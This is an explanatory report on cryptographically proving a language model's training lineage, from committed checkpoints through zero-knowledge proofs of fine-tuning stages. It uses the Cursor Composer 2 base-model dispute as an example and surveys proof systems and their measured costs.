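# Linking proofs of training stages into a verifiable record from base checkpoint to deployed model

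## What is a training lineage, and what would it take to prove one?

A large language model consists of a program and a long list of numbers, called its weights. Developers typically train a first version on an enormous body of text, adjust it in several further rounds, and compress the result before customers use it. A model's training lineage is the history of those steps: which weights each step started from, what the developer did to them and with which data, and which weights came out. A checkpoint is the saved weights of a model at one moment. A stage is one training run or weight transformation that takes one or more checkpoints as input and outputs a new one.

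Outsiders mostly learn a model's lineage from the developer, if at all. For them to check it, the developer would have to commit to each checkpoint so that nobody can swap it later, then prove that each stage turned one committed checkpoint into the next. Cryptographers have tools for both, and the main difficulty is applying them to computations as large as training.

### A running example

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 8 billion weights and publishes it. At 16 bits per weight, the file is about 16 gigabytes. A company downloads the file, trains the model further and sells access to the result.

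| Stage | Starts from | What the developer does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | random numbers | trains the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection | W0, the base checkpoint |
| Supervised fine-tuning | W0 | trains it to imitate example answers | W1 |
| Preference training | W1 | shows it pairs of answers and trains it towards the one that people marked as better | W2 |
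| Reinforcement learning | W2 | lets it attempt tasks, scores the attempts and reinforces what scored well | W3 |
| 4-bit quantization | W3 | rounds every weight to one of 16 levels, which shrinks the file to roughly 4 gigabytes | W4 |
| Serving | W4 | loads the weights on its machines and opens a serving endpoint, the interface through which users send inputs | the served model |

Real lineages are less linear than this. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, produced its coding model Composer 2. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and continued its pretraining mostly on code, first on shorter texts and then on longer ones. It then did a short round of supervised fine-tuning, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. To make serving faster,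 Cursor also added new layers, which it trained first on top of a checkpoint from the middle of continued pretraining and then jointly with the rest of the model. These layers form a branch that leaves the main line of training and later rejoins it, so a lineage is in general a graph and only sometimes a chain.

### A dispute over an undisclosed base

When Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026, its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, credited the improvement to the company's first continued pretraining run but did not name the base model. VentureBeat reports that within hours a developer known as Fynn routed the editor's traffic through a local proxy and found the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in an outgoing request. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees with the discovery instead, but the accounts agree that Cursor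 then confirmed the base. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", as quoted in Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. In a 20 March statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot welcomed the use of its model and described an authorized commercial partnership. Cursor had not stolen the model, but VentureBeat raises the possibility that it did not at first meet the licence's attribution terms.

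In April, two US House committees wrote to Cursor's parent company about its use of Chinese models (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Their inquiry led in November to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out such models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

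The technical evidence here was thin. The identifier is a label that somebody typed. It was truthful, but a different label would have worked just as well, and the previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception. Everything after the discovery was testimony. There is little reason to doubt it, since Cursor was admitting something inconvenient and Moonshot agreed, but testimony soon becomes insufficient as the questions get more detailed. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. The Decoder reports this as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different quantity, and outsiders could not check either figure. When Composer 2.5 followed in May, Cursor did name the base as the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, but that statement would be true whether the engineers had gone back to Moonshot's original weights or continued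 from Composer 2.

### Fixing a checkpoint

The simplest tool for this purpose is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits whether the input is a single word or all 16 gigabytes of W0. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of one weight produces a hash with no visible relation to the old one. Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are far more possible files than 256-bit strings, but nobody knows a feasible way to find such a pair.

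If the laboratory posts the hash of W0, anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash and compare. Matching hashes show, for all practical purposes, that the files are the same, but a mismatch doesn't show whether one model was trained from the other. Fine-tuning can change nearly every number in W0, and the hash of W1 then looks no more like the hash of W0 than an unrelated model's hash does. A hash would therefore not have resolved the Composer 2 affair even if Cursor had published its weights. The public can hash Kimi K2.5, but Cursor updated the full set of weights in reinforcement learning, so comparing the two hashes would not have revealed a connection between the models.

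The company in the running example has a further problem, since it wants to keep W1 secret and still pin itself down. It can do this with a commitment. One way to make one is to draw a long random string r and publish

C1 = H(W1, r),

the hash of the weights and the random string together. The company can later open the commitment by revealing W1 and r, and anybody can then recompute C1. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, give the two properties that a commitment must have. It is binding: the company cannot open it to a different value. And it is hiding: the string reveals nothing about what lies behind it. The random r is there for the hiding. With a bare hash, a rival who suspected that W1 was just some public model under a new name could hash that model and see whether the strings matched. For W0, which is public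 anyway, a bare hash does the job.

A weight commitment fixes only the weights. The company could commit to 8 billion random numbers, and the commitment would look normal.

### Signatures, and signatures by machines

A digital signature ties a statement to the holder of a key. The signer keeps one key private and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the signature. The usual security requirement is that an attacker who has collected many signed messages still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. If the laboratory signs the sentence "this is the hash of our base checkpoint", the signature shows that the holder of the laboratory's key made the statement, but not that the statement is true. A signed claim is a statement of this kind, whose author has been authenticated but whose content has not been checked.

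The laboratory's signature on W0 does not carry over to W1, so for W1 the reader has only the word of the company that did the fine-tuning. Signed photographs have the same weakness. Under C2PA, an industry standard for media provenance, a camera can sign each picture it takes. Balan and colleagues point out that the signature stops matching as soon as anybody crops the picture. Editing software can sign the cropped version, but the viewer then has to trust that software.

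Hardware attestation shifts that trust from the company to a chip and its manufacturer. Some processors have a built-in key, which they can use to sign a hash of the code they load. A remote party can then check which program ran, such as a particular fine-tuning script. Balan and colleagues note that such protected hardware is typically far more efficient than cryptographic proof, but that attackers can compromise it.

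### Proving a stage without showing it

In a cryptographic proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. In the running example, the company is the prover, and the verifier might be a customer, an auditor or a court-appointed expert. If the company handed over the weights and data so that the verifier could repeat the training, the company would reveal everything it wants to protect, and the verifier would have to pay for the whole computation again.

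With a zero-knowledge proof the company can keep its secrets. For the fine-tuning stage the statement would run roughly as follows. The prover knows weights W0 and W1 and a dataset D such that the published commitments C0, C1 and CD open to them, and such that

W1 = Train(W0, D, s),

where s stands for the declared settings, including any randomness that the procedure uses. The proof must have three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false one. Zero-knowledge means that the exchange reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Many practical systems guarantee soundness only against provers with limited computing power, and cryptographers then speak of an argument, though the looser word "proof" is common for both. Many are also non-interactive: the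 prover produces one file, and any number of people can check it later. A public record needs this, because its future readers cannot all question the company in person.

The phrase "the prover knows" matters in the statement because proving that something exists doesn't show that the prover has it. Balan and colleagues illustrate this with SHA-256. At least two different 257-bit inputs must share a hash, because there are twice as many inputs as outputs, but a person can easily prove this without knowing any such pair. The same problem arises with a lineage. Since r can be anything, practically every string C1 is a commitment to properly trained weights for some r. The existence of such weights is therefore not evidence, and the company has to prove that it holds them.

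The company also cannot hide everything, because the verifier must know which computation the proof is about. The training procedure and model architecture are therefore generally public, even when the weights and data are not. Balan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check such proofs in private and issue certificates. That would protect trade secrets, but the public would have the regulator's signed claim instead of a proof.

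Researchers have already built this kind of link on a very small scale, between an original image and its altered version. PhotoProof, a system reviewed by Balan and colleagues, lets someone prove that a cropped or rotated picture comes from an original signed by secure hardware, without showing the original. It took 306 seconds to generate a proof for a 128-by-128-pixel image. A later library, ZK-IMG, was about a hundred times faster. A training stage has the same logical form, but its computation is vastly larger than a crop.

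### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about where a model comes from tend to mix up four questions.

*Are these the same weights?* An auditor who holds a file and the opening of a commitment can settle this in one computation.

*Who says so?* This is a matter for signatures. A proof is valid or invalid whoever sends it, and it carries no author's name.

To check whether the declared procedure was followed, the auditor needs a proof of training, which is a cryptographic proof that the committed weights came from running the declared procedure on the committed data. An auditor who trusts the chip can use hardware attestation instead.

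People find out whether a model is good by testing it. A proof of its training lineage can be valid even if the model is biased, because a company can follow its declared procedure exactly on biased data.

A lineage proof answers only the questions about identity and procedure. The Composer 2 affair raised all four questions. Fynn's charge was about descent. Robinson's reply was partly about performance, stressing that the benchmark scores were very different from those of the original Kimi, and both men could be right. John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, told Jones that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". A proved descent from Kimi K2.5 would establish where Composer 2 came from, but not whether that allegation is true.

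The technology would not have forced Cursor to name its base either. A company can begin its record with a commitment to unnamed weights and still prove every later stage. Readers would then see the origin marked as unknown, which is at least harder to overlook than an omission from a launch post. If the company claims a public base, anyone can check the first link by hashing the downloaded weights. If the base is secret, the record also needs its developer's signature, because the proof alone cannot show whose weights they were.

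### How much of the chain existed in 2025

Balan and colleagues divided the lifecycle of an AI system into checking the raw data, preparing the training set, training, evaluation, inference (running the model on a user's input) and unlearning (removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model). They found cryptographic work on all six processes, with data preparation the least developed. Most of the work covered a single process, and few systems linked the output of one step to the input of the next. They knew of no implementation of the whole pipeline, which they attributed to the field being young and to the effort needed to design the proofs.

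A proof of training shows that a properly trained model exists, and a proof of inference shows that some model gave a particular answer to a particular input. Unless the two proofs are linked, a user who holds both cannot tell whether they refer to the same model. The two kinds of proof often rely on incompatible systems, which may, for example, round the weights differently. Balan and colleagues name ZKAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, as a partial exception. It produces proofs of training and inference that link directly, with costs from $108 for a copyright audit to $8,456 for an audit of what the model would have done under changed conditions. Linking is therefore feasible, at least for the limited models that proofs of training could handle at the time.

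For the rest of the pipeline, they proposed a design but did not build it. They rejected a single proof of the whole pipeline because it would have to be reworked for each new architecture and would prove the training again with every answer. Instead, each process should check the commitments it receives from the previous one, do its work, commit to the new outputs, and prove that it did all this correctly.

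Their six-part division is coarse for describing a lineage. Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning would all fall under "training", and quantization has no category of its own. Balan and colleagues expected that existing proofs of training would need only minor adjustment for fine-tuning that updates every weight, but that methods that update a small subset would need their own proofs. The first work they found specifically on zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning, by Garg and colleagues, proposed using signatures to authenticate the committed inputs but gave no implementation details for the proof system. The other fine-tuning tool in the survey, vTune, plants hidden triggers in the training data and looks for their effect in the model's answers. This gives statistical evidence that some fine-tuning on the data took place, but no guarantee about the method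 used.

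## How does the proof of one stage attach to the stage before it?

Linking one stage's proof to the previous stage's proof takes little more than comparing two short strings. The comparison is meaningful only if both proofs are about commitments to the weights and nobody can open the same commitment to two different sets of weights.

### The statement for one stage

The statement for the fine-tuning stage in the previous section has the same form for any other stage. The public part consists of an input commitment Cin, an output commitment Cout, a data commitment CD and a procedure P. The prover shows that it can open these commitments to weights Win and Wout and a dataset D such that

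Wout = P(Win, D, s).

As before, s stands for the run's settings and randomness. A company that picks its own randomness can try many values and keep the run it likes best. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues therefore have the trainer commit to the randomness, and they note that the verifier could supply it instead. Their working system handles logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input feature. The starting weights are public, so their statement needs no input commitment.

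*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves nearly the same statement for language models. Its public inputs are a hash of the starting weights, a commitment to the data and a description of the training program, and its output is a hash of the final weights with a proof. The equation holds only approximately, because proof systems calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime (a finite field), while training uses decimal fractions. The system therefore accepts each updated weight if it lies within a small interval around the exact result. A dishonest trainer could use that interval to nudge the weights at every step, so the public description of P has to include the permitted deviation, as it does in this system.

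### The boundary check

A reader with valid proofs for stages i and i+1 can check that the stages connect by confirming that the output commitment of stage i is identical to the input commitment of stage i+1. This check requires no secrets and no help from the company.

A toy lineage shows what could go wrong. The model has two weights, and the commitment is their sum, which is insecure but easy to follow.

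| Stage | Procedure | Weights afterwards | Toy commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (base) | | (2, 5) | 7 |
| 1 | add (1, −2) | (3, 3) | 6 |
| 2 | add (2, 1) | (5, 4) | 9 |
| 3 | round each weight to the nearest multiple of 4 | (4, 4) | 8 |

The public record consists of three proofs, for 7 → 6, 6 → 9 and 9 → 8, and both boundaries match. Suppose the company has copied a competitor's model with weights (6, 0). It proves stage 1 honestly but starts stage 2 from the copied weights, which also add up to 6. Stage 2 gives (8, 1), with sum 9, and stage 3 gives (8, 0), with sum 8. The commitments in the record are the same as before, and all three proofs are valid. Yet the final model was trained from the competitor's weights, and the first proof covers weights the company has discarded.

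A binding commitment rules this out. The argument uses a property called knowledge soundness, which makes precise the idea that the prover must know the weights: an algorithm with full access to a successful prover could extract them. Imagine running this extraction on the proofs on either side of a boundary. If it produces the same weights twice, the stages connect. If it produces two different sets, the prover had two openings for one string and has broken the commitment. For a chain of n stages this gives

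chance of a false chain passing ≤ e1 + e2 + … + en + eb,

where each e is the chance that a cheating prover passes that stage without valid openings, and eb is the chance that it finds two openings for any of the commitments. The bound holds even if the failures are related, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances. With an error of 2^−100 per proof and 2^−120 for the commitment, three stages stay below 2^−98, and a million proved steps would still be near 2^−80. Weak evidence adds up much faster. Ten stages that each let a fake through 1 percent of the time could give a chain that fails 10 percent of the time. None of this covers the numerical deviation that the procedure permits, which accumulates separately.

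Some efficient proof systems use commitments with a weaker guarantee. Garg and colleagues use a list commitment inside a single proof, which ties the prover to a short list of possible contents instead of exactly one, because this makes proofs smaller and reduces the computation they need. If a record used a list commitment to link two stages, the proof of the earlier stage could be about one entry on the list and the proof of the later stage about another, so the record would need another condition that singles out one entry.

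### File hashes, trees and polynomials

The file hash from the previous section is binding and anyone can compute it, but it is awkward to use inside a proof because proving anything about the weights also requires proving the entire hash calculation. SHA-256 manipulates individual bits, which takes many operations to express in finite-field arithmetic. Designers of proof systems have therefore developed hash functions, such as Poseidon, that use field arithmetic directly.

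A Merkle tree divides the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. If the laboratory splits the 8 billion weights of W0 into about a million blocks of 15 kilobytes each, it can later reveal one block and prove that the block belongs to the model using only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. This suits inspections of a single layer. It also suits datasets. Akgül and colleagues put each training example in its own leaf, together with its source, its licence and a hash of the code that prepared it.

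A polynomial commitment treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial. The toy weights (3, 3) become 3 + 3X, and (6, 0) becomes the constant 6. The prover commits to the polynomial and can later prove its value at any point without revealing the coefficients. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so their values at a randomly chosen point almost always differ. For 8 billion weights and a field of about 2^254 numbers, the chance of an accidental match is below 2^−220. The sum in the toy example is the polynomial's value at X = 1, the only point where 3 + 3X equals 6, and the company could cheat because it knew that point in advance.

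The drawbacks depend on the commitment scheme. KZG, a common one, gives very short proofs but needs a trusted setup, in which somebody generates the public parameters from a secret number and must then destroy the number. If anyone keeps it, they can open commitments falsely, and no stage boundary that relies on those commitments can be trusted. Schemes based on inner-product arguments (IPA) need no trusted setup, but their proofs take longer to check. In *Artemis*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) timed both on proofs of inference for a small version of the language model GPT-2. Checking one proof took 14 milliseconds with KZG and 6.6 seconds with IPA.

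### When the same weights have different commitments

Honest parties can still produce different commitments to the same weights. The laboratory may have published a SHA-256 hash, while the company's proof system uses polynomial commitments. Two proof systems may calculate in different fields, or one may store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers and the other as integers. Even within a single scheme, committing to W1 twice with fresh randomness gives two commitments that look unrelated, as the hiding property requires.

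The last case is easy to fix by committing once and using the same string on both sides of the boundary. If another company carries out the next stage, it needs the random string r along with the weights. r is a few dozen bytes long and reveals nothing new about the weights, since the recipient already has them.

In the other cases, the prover also needs an equality proof showing that it knows weights W and random strings r and r' such that the first commitment opens to W with r and the second to W with r'. Balan and colleagues considered joining proofs of training and inference this way, but doubted that it would be efficient. When the weights are public, this proof is unnecessary because a reader can compute both commitments from the same file.

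If two stages encode the weights differently, their commitments can contain different numbers, and no honest prover can then show that they are equal. Akgül and colleagues, for example, keep 14 binary digits after the point by default, so weights are stored in steps of about 0.00006, and a weight of 0.00001 becomes zero. The company can declare the rounding as a separate stage and prove that it was done correctly.

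### What the link costs

Cryptographers call a proof system commit-and-prove if it can prove statements directly about the values in existing commitments. A single proof shows both that the computation is correct and that part of the prover's secret input matches the contents of a commitment made outside the proof. The stage relation above has this form, with three such commitments.

Until recently, this second part often took longer than the first. Lycklama and colleagues found that, with earlier methods, checking the commitment took more than 90 percent of the prover's time for some models. The obvious method is to recompute the commitment inside the proof. With Poseidon, this made proofs 3 to 18 times slower to generate than proofs without any commitment, and for the GPT-2 model, which has 81 million weights, it needed more than the 4,096 gigabytes of memory on the team's largest machine.

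Artemis, the system the paper introduces, replaces the recomputation with a check at a single random point. The prover learns this point only after fixing the weights it uses inside the proof. It then evaluates the weight polynomial at the point inside the proof and opens the outside commitment at the same point, and the verifier compares the two values. If the prover knew the point earlier, it could use other weights and add a correction that makes the values agree. A random mask hides the true value, which would otherwise reveal an equation that the secret weights satisfy. A second random number, chosen after the prover has committed to the mask, stops the prover from using the mask to cheat. For VGG, an image classifier with 15 million weights, a proof with a commitment had taken 11.5 times as much work as a proof without one, and Artemis reduced this to 1.1 times. Across all seven models,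 the ratio was at most 1.15 with KZG and 1.45 with IPA.

These figures come from proofs of inference on models far smaller than the one in the running example. A training stage involves much more computation between its two boundary commitments, so the check should be a smaller share of the total. That may not hold for systems that commit to the weights after every training step, such as Kaizen (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, 2024).

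Boundary commitments must also keep the committed values hidden over many uses. C1 appears in the proofs of the stage that produced W1 and the stage that starts from it, and possibly in thousands of proofs about W1's answers. Lycklama and colleagues found that each proof in VerITAS, a system for proving edits to photographs, reveals a little about the committed value. The usual remedy is to add enough random numbers at the start to mask the leaks, but it fails here because nobody knows in advance how many proofs will refer to the commitment.

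### Separate proofs or one proof of proofs

If the company leaves the proofs separate, the reader of a four-stage record checks four proofs and three boundaries. Each stage can use whichever proof system suits it, provided the commitments at each boundary match or are linked by an equality proof. Another company can later extend the chain without changing the existing proofs.

Recursive composition leaves the reader with less to check. In the running example, the statement for preference training would become that the prover knows a valid proof that C0 leads to C1, and knows openings for which preference training leads from C1 to C2. Checking this one proof indirectly checks both stages. Doing this after every step of a long computation is called incrementally verifiable computation. Kaizen works this way, so neither its proof size nor its checking time depends on the number of training steps.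 Akgül and colleagues instead use a tree, combining the proofs of single steps into one proof per epoch (a pass through the training data) and then combining the epoch proofs. Each epoch proof shows the hashes at the epoch's start and end.

Recursion has a clear advantage within a stage, where thousands of steps repeat the same calculation, but it is less obviously worth the trouble between stages. The new proof has to include the old system's checking procedure in its own computation, which is awkward if the two systems use different fields. If only the first and last commitments remain public, an auditor can no longer ask about the checkpoints between them. The security argument is also harder than the simple sum above, because extracting the weights of an early stage means working backwards through every later proof. One reasonable design would use recursion inside each stage and keep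 the commitments at stage boundaries public, but none of these papers joins the proofs of two separate training stages in practice.

Either arrangement differs from a single proof of everything, which Balan and colleagues rejected. They objected that such a proof would have to be redesigned for each architecture, that training would have to be proved repeatedly, and that methods that are fast for training may be slow for inference, and vice versa. Recursion avoids the repetition because the prover creates the training proof once and later proofs only check it. Balan and colleagues compare their own pipeline to incrementally verifiable computation.

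Proof-carrying data generalizes this approach to lineages that branch and rejoin, as Composer 2's does. Each new proof covers the stage that combines the parents and the checking of every parent's proof. With separate proofs, the stage relation gets a second input commitment, and the reader checks two boundaries instead of one. The error bound still has one term per stage, however many paths run through that stage.

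### A digest of the weights or of their history

A boundary only works if both sides compute the string from the same thing. Akgül and colleagues define their digest ht, the short string for the model after step t, in two ways. In one place it is a hash of the current weights:

ht = H(weights at step t).

A few lines later it is a running hash, which combines the previous digest with a hash of the latest update, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and a description of the batch:

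h(t+1) = H(ht, H(update), learning rate, batch details).

These are different quantities. Someone who has only the final checkpoint can compute the first, but computing the second also requires the starting digest and every update since, in order, with each update's learning rate and batch details. A customer who receives the weights has none of these extra records, and the trainer may have deleted them.

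In the toy lineage, the weights (3, 3) came from (2, 5) by adding (1, −2), but they could also have come from (0, 0) by adding (3, 3). Both routes give the same weight digest but different history digests. If stage 1 ended with a history digest and stage 2 began with a hash of its starting weights, the strings would differ even though the weights were identical, and an honest chain would fail the check. The history digest is still useful for fixing the order of steps within a stage, but the stage should end with a weight digest, and its proof should cover the connection between the two digests.

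### Where the chain begins

Nothing precedes the first commitment, C0, so it relies on the published hash of an open model or the developer's signature on a closed one. With an open model, the reader also computes C0 from the downloaded file, using the commitment format the proofs require.

With a closed model, the laboratory can sign C0 and give the weights and the random string to the company under contract. Garg and colleagues suggest something similar for small models trained on a large model's outputs. The large model's developer signs either a commitment to those outputs or the outputs themselves, in which case the prover shows that it knows valid signatures. They expect either option to require far less computation than proving the training.

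A record that goes back to pretraining starts from random numbers. If a public seed generates those numbers, the record needs neither a file nor a signature for its starting point. If the trainer could choose the numbers freely, they could start from an already trained model and leave its origin out of the record.

Akgül and colleagues also suggest that a notary, such as a public registry, record the first hash, the data commitment and the training description before training starts. This prevents the company from rewriting its declared plan after seeing the result, though it could still register several plans and publish only one.

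A complete chain shows that a valid path leads from the first checkpoint to the last, but not that the company took only that path. The company may have trained ten versions of W2 from W1 and recorded one, or continued training a copy of W1 on data it wanted to keep secret. Each hidden branch could have its own valid proof, and a reader couldn't detect the branch from the published chain.

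## Which supervised, preference and reinforcement stages can be proved today?

Of the systems described here, the one that handles the largest model proves a single step of supervised fine-tuning on a language model with 13 billion weights. The trainer froze those weights and adjusted only small matrices added to them. For preference training and reinforcement learning, the same research offers usable parts and lists of requirements, but no measured proof of a stage. Some of the "proofs of training" that need the least computation also leave out where a model came from, so they cannot link two checkpoints.

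### A test for links

A proof can link two checkpoints in the record only if it takes the starting weights as a committed input and shows that the declared procedure turned them into the final weights. A trajectory proof can do this because it checks the update steps between them. An outcome proof establishes a property of the final weights, such as their loss on given data, without checking how the trainer reached them. The statement being proved may or may not include the starting weights.

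The clearest case of a statement without an origin comes from Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*. They consider models whose loss, the number that measures how badly the model fits its data, has a single lowest point w*. Their prover shows that the final weights w lie close to w*, without having to know w*. At the lowest point the gradient (the slope of the loss in every direction) is zero. If the loss is convex and includes a penalty of λ/2 times the squared size of the weights, the gradient has to grow at a rate of at least λ as the weights move away from w*. This gives

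distance from w to w* ≤ (size of the gradient at w) / λ.

For example, a model with one weight might have the loss ½(w − 2)² + ½w², so that λ is 1. The gradient is 2w − 2, and the loss is lowest at w = 1. At a final weight of 1.05, the gradient is 0.1, so the formula guarantees that the weight is within 0.1 of the minimum. The true distance is 0.05. A trainer who started at 0 and another who started at a competitor's weight of 5 would both end near 1 and could give the same proof.

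Tan and colleagues see this independence from the training method as an advantage because it removes the trainer's choice of randomness. They trained 1,000 models that differed only in their random seed. By picking among them, a dishonest trainer could move up to 13.4 percent of the confident predictions towards the opposite answer, and each of those models would have a valid trajectory proof. A seed supplied by the verifier does not suit a public record, because a company cannot retrain its model for every new reader. Deriving the seed from a hash of the data commitment doesn't help either, because the trainer can redraw the random string inside the commitment until the hash gives a convenient seed.

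The method relies on the loss having a single lowest point. Tan and colleagues tested it on two simple classifiers, logistic regression and support vector machines. A language model's loss has many low regions, and which one training reaches depends on the starting weights.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026, *zkLLMPoT*) designed an outcome proof for language models. The auditor chooses what to measure, the trainer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor reveal the test texts, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. The trainer then proves the loss that the committed weights reach on those texts. The proof doesn't cover the backward pass or the optimizer, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on the length of training. The benchmarks covered only parts of the proved computation. For those parts, proving took 41 to 59 seconds on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights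 and 131 seconds at 13 billion, and checking took less than half a second.

The system can also prove that a model improves on a committed reference checkpoint. This statement contains two weight commitments, but it fails the test for a link because it doesn't show that one model was trained from the other. The company in the running example could commit to a competitor's model as W1 and validly prove that it has a lower loss than W0 on the auditor's texts, even though W1 was not derived from W0. A lineage record can therefore include such a proof as a property of a checkpoint, but not as evidence for the edge between two checkpoints.

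Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) take an intermediate approach in *ZKPROV*. Their system ties a model and its answers to a dataset signed by an authority, without proving every training step. They claim a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the data. A lineage also needs to link the data to the change in the weights. Anyone who holds two checkpoints of the same shape can calculate the difference between them, but having that difference and a signed dataset does not show that one produced the other. In the toy lineage of the previous section, (3, 3) minus (2, 5) is (1, −2) whether the company trained on the signed data or typed the numbers in. To show that the data produced the difference, a proof has to include the gradient calculations, which Namazi and colleagues set out to avoid because they take so much computation to prove.

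### What one training step contains

A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples and the trainer calculates the loss. In the backward pass, the trainer works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which shows how the loss would change with each weight. The update then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A trajectory proof has to cover all three parts of every step and show that each step starts with the weights the previous step produced.

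Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which proof systems handle well. The sumcheck method reduces a claim about a huge sum of products to a claim about one randomly chosen point, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat the multiplication. Other operations are harder to prove. For example, many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and can't be written as a short formula of additions and multiplications.

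*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reduces ReLU to arithmetic that the verifier can check. For each number that enters a ReLU, the prover also commits to its absolute value and to a sign, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Multiplying the two gives the correct output, so −3 becomes 3 × 0 = 0 and 5 becomes 5 × 1 = 5. These extra commitments also separate the layers and steps from each other, so the prover can stack the equations of many steps and prove them together in any order. On a network with 8 layers and 10 million weights, proving took less than a second per batch of 64 images.

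Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, handles a network of similar size but takes 15 minutes per step with batches of 16 images. The two times are not directly comparable, since the networks differ and Kaizen's time includes recursive composition. In return, Kaizen produces a single 1.63-megabyte proof that takes 130 milliseconds to check. The trainer does not need to fix the number of steps in advance, and a later stage can start from the weight commitment at the end of any step. For Kaizen to follow an earlier stage, its first step must start from that stage's output commitment.

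*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) applies recursion to recurrent networks, which read a text one piece at a time and carry a memory forward. Its prover took 70.1 seconds per step on a network with 12 million weights. The proof is 165 kilobytes and takes 20 milliseconds to check.

### Fine-tuning a small addition to a large model

All of these networks are roughly a thousandth of the size of the 8-billion-weight model in the running example. The systems that reach language models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The trainer freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

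W' = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together contain 131,072, less than one percent as many, and the trainer updates only those. The prover still has to prove both the forward pass through the full model and the gradient's path back through its layers, but it can skip the gradients and updates for the frozen weights.

Liao, Wang and colleagues built a system of this kind, *VeriLoRA*, and presented it in February 2026. It passes the test for links because the prover commits to the base model's weights and the initial values of the small matrices before proving anything. The prover uses sumcheck for the matrix multiplications. For functions such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, the prover shows that every input-output pair appears in a public table of 65,536 entries. If the inputs span too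 wide a range for one table, the prover splits each input into five digits and looks up each digit separately.

Proving one fine-tuning step on a single text took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion, on one data-centre GPU. Checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. Liao and colleagues describe proving as about three orders of magnitude slower than ordinary fine-tuning, but their figures for the 3-billion-weight model show a smaller slowdown, a factor of 137 (122 seconds against 0.89).

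Committing to the weights took another 156 to 554 seconds, reported separately. In a longer run this time should matter less, because the base weights stay frozen and the trainer can reuse their commitment. The commitments are 136 to 233 megabytes, so a public record would hold a hash of each one instead.

The experiment was also simpler than most fine-tuning because it adjusted only one type of matrix in each layer and used the plainest update rule, which subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient. Akgül and colleagues cover AdamW, a common rule that also keeps running averages of past gradients. By their own measurements, proving takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step with texts of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and checking the final proof takes less than 200 milliseconds. They also report that the approximations needed for proving raise perplexity, a measure of how poorly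 a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 percent. A company that wants the proof has to serve this slightly worse model, because a model trained in the ordinary way would have different weights.

### A thousand steps

Fine-tuning runs often take hundreds or thousands of steps. Multiplying the published times by 1,000 gives a rough estimate of how long it would take to prove the steps one after another.

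| System | Model | One step covers | Time per step | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL, Sun and colleagues | image classifier, 10 million weights | 64 images | under 1 second | under 17 minutes |
| Kaizen, Abbaszadeh and colleagues | image classifier, 10 million weights | 16 images | 15 minutes | 250 hours |
| SUMMER, Li and Fan | recurrent text model, 12 million weights | one batch | 70.1 seconds | 19 hours |
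| VeriLoRA, Liao and colleagues | language model, 13 billion weights, mostly frozen | 1 text | 249 seconds | 69 hours |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, Akgül and colleagues | language model, base weights frozen | texts of 2,048 tokens | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds | 5 to 9 hours |

The figures in the last column cover different workloads, so they don't rank the systems. Kaizen's 250 hours would cover 16,000 images and updates to every weight of a small network. VeriLoRA's 69 hours would cover 1,000 texts and updates to a small fraction of the weights in a network 1,300 times as large. If VeriLoRA's proving time grew in proportion to the number of texts, proving one pass over a fine-tuning set of 10,000 texts would take 29 days.

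Training steps can be proved in parallel, though. Once training is over, the trainer knows the weights before and after every step and can give different steps to different machines. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. The verifier must also check a separate proof for each VeriLoRA step, which takes 3.7 seconds per proof, or about an hour for 1,000 steps.

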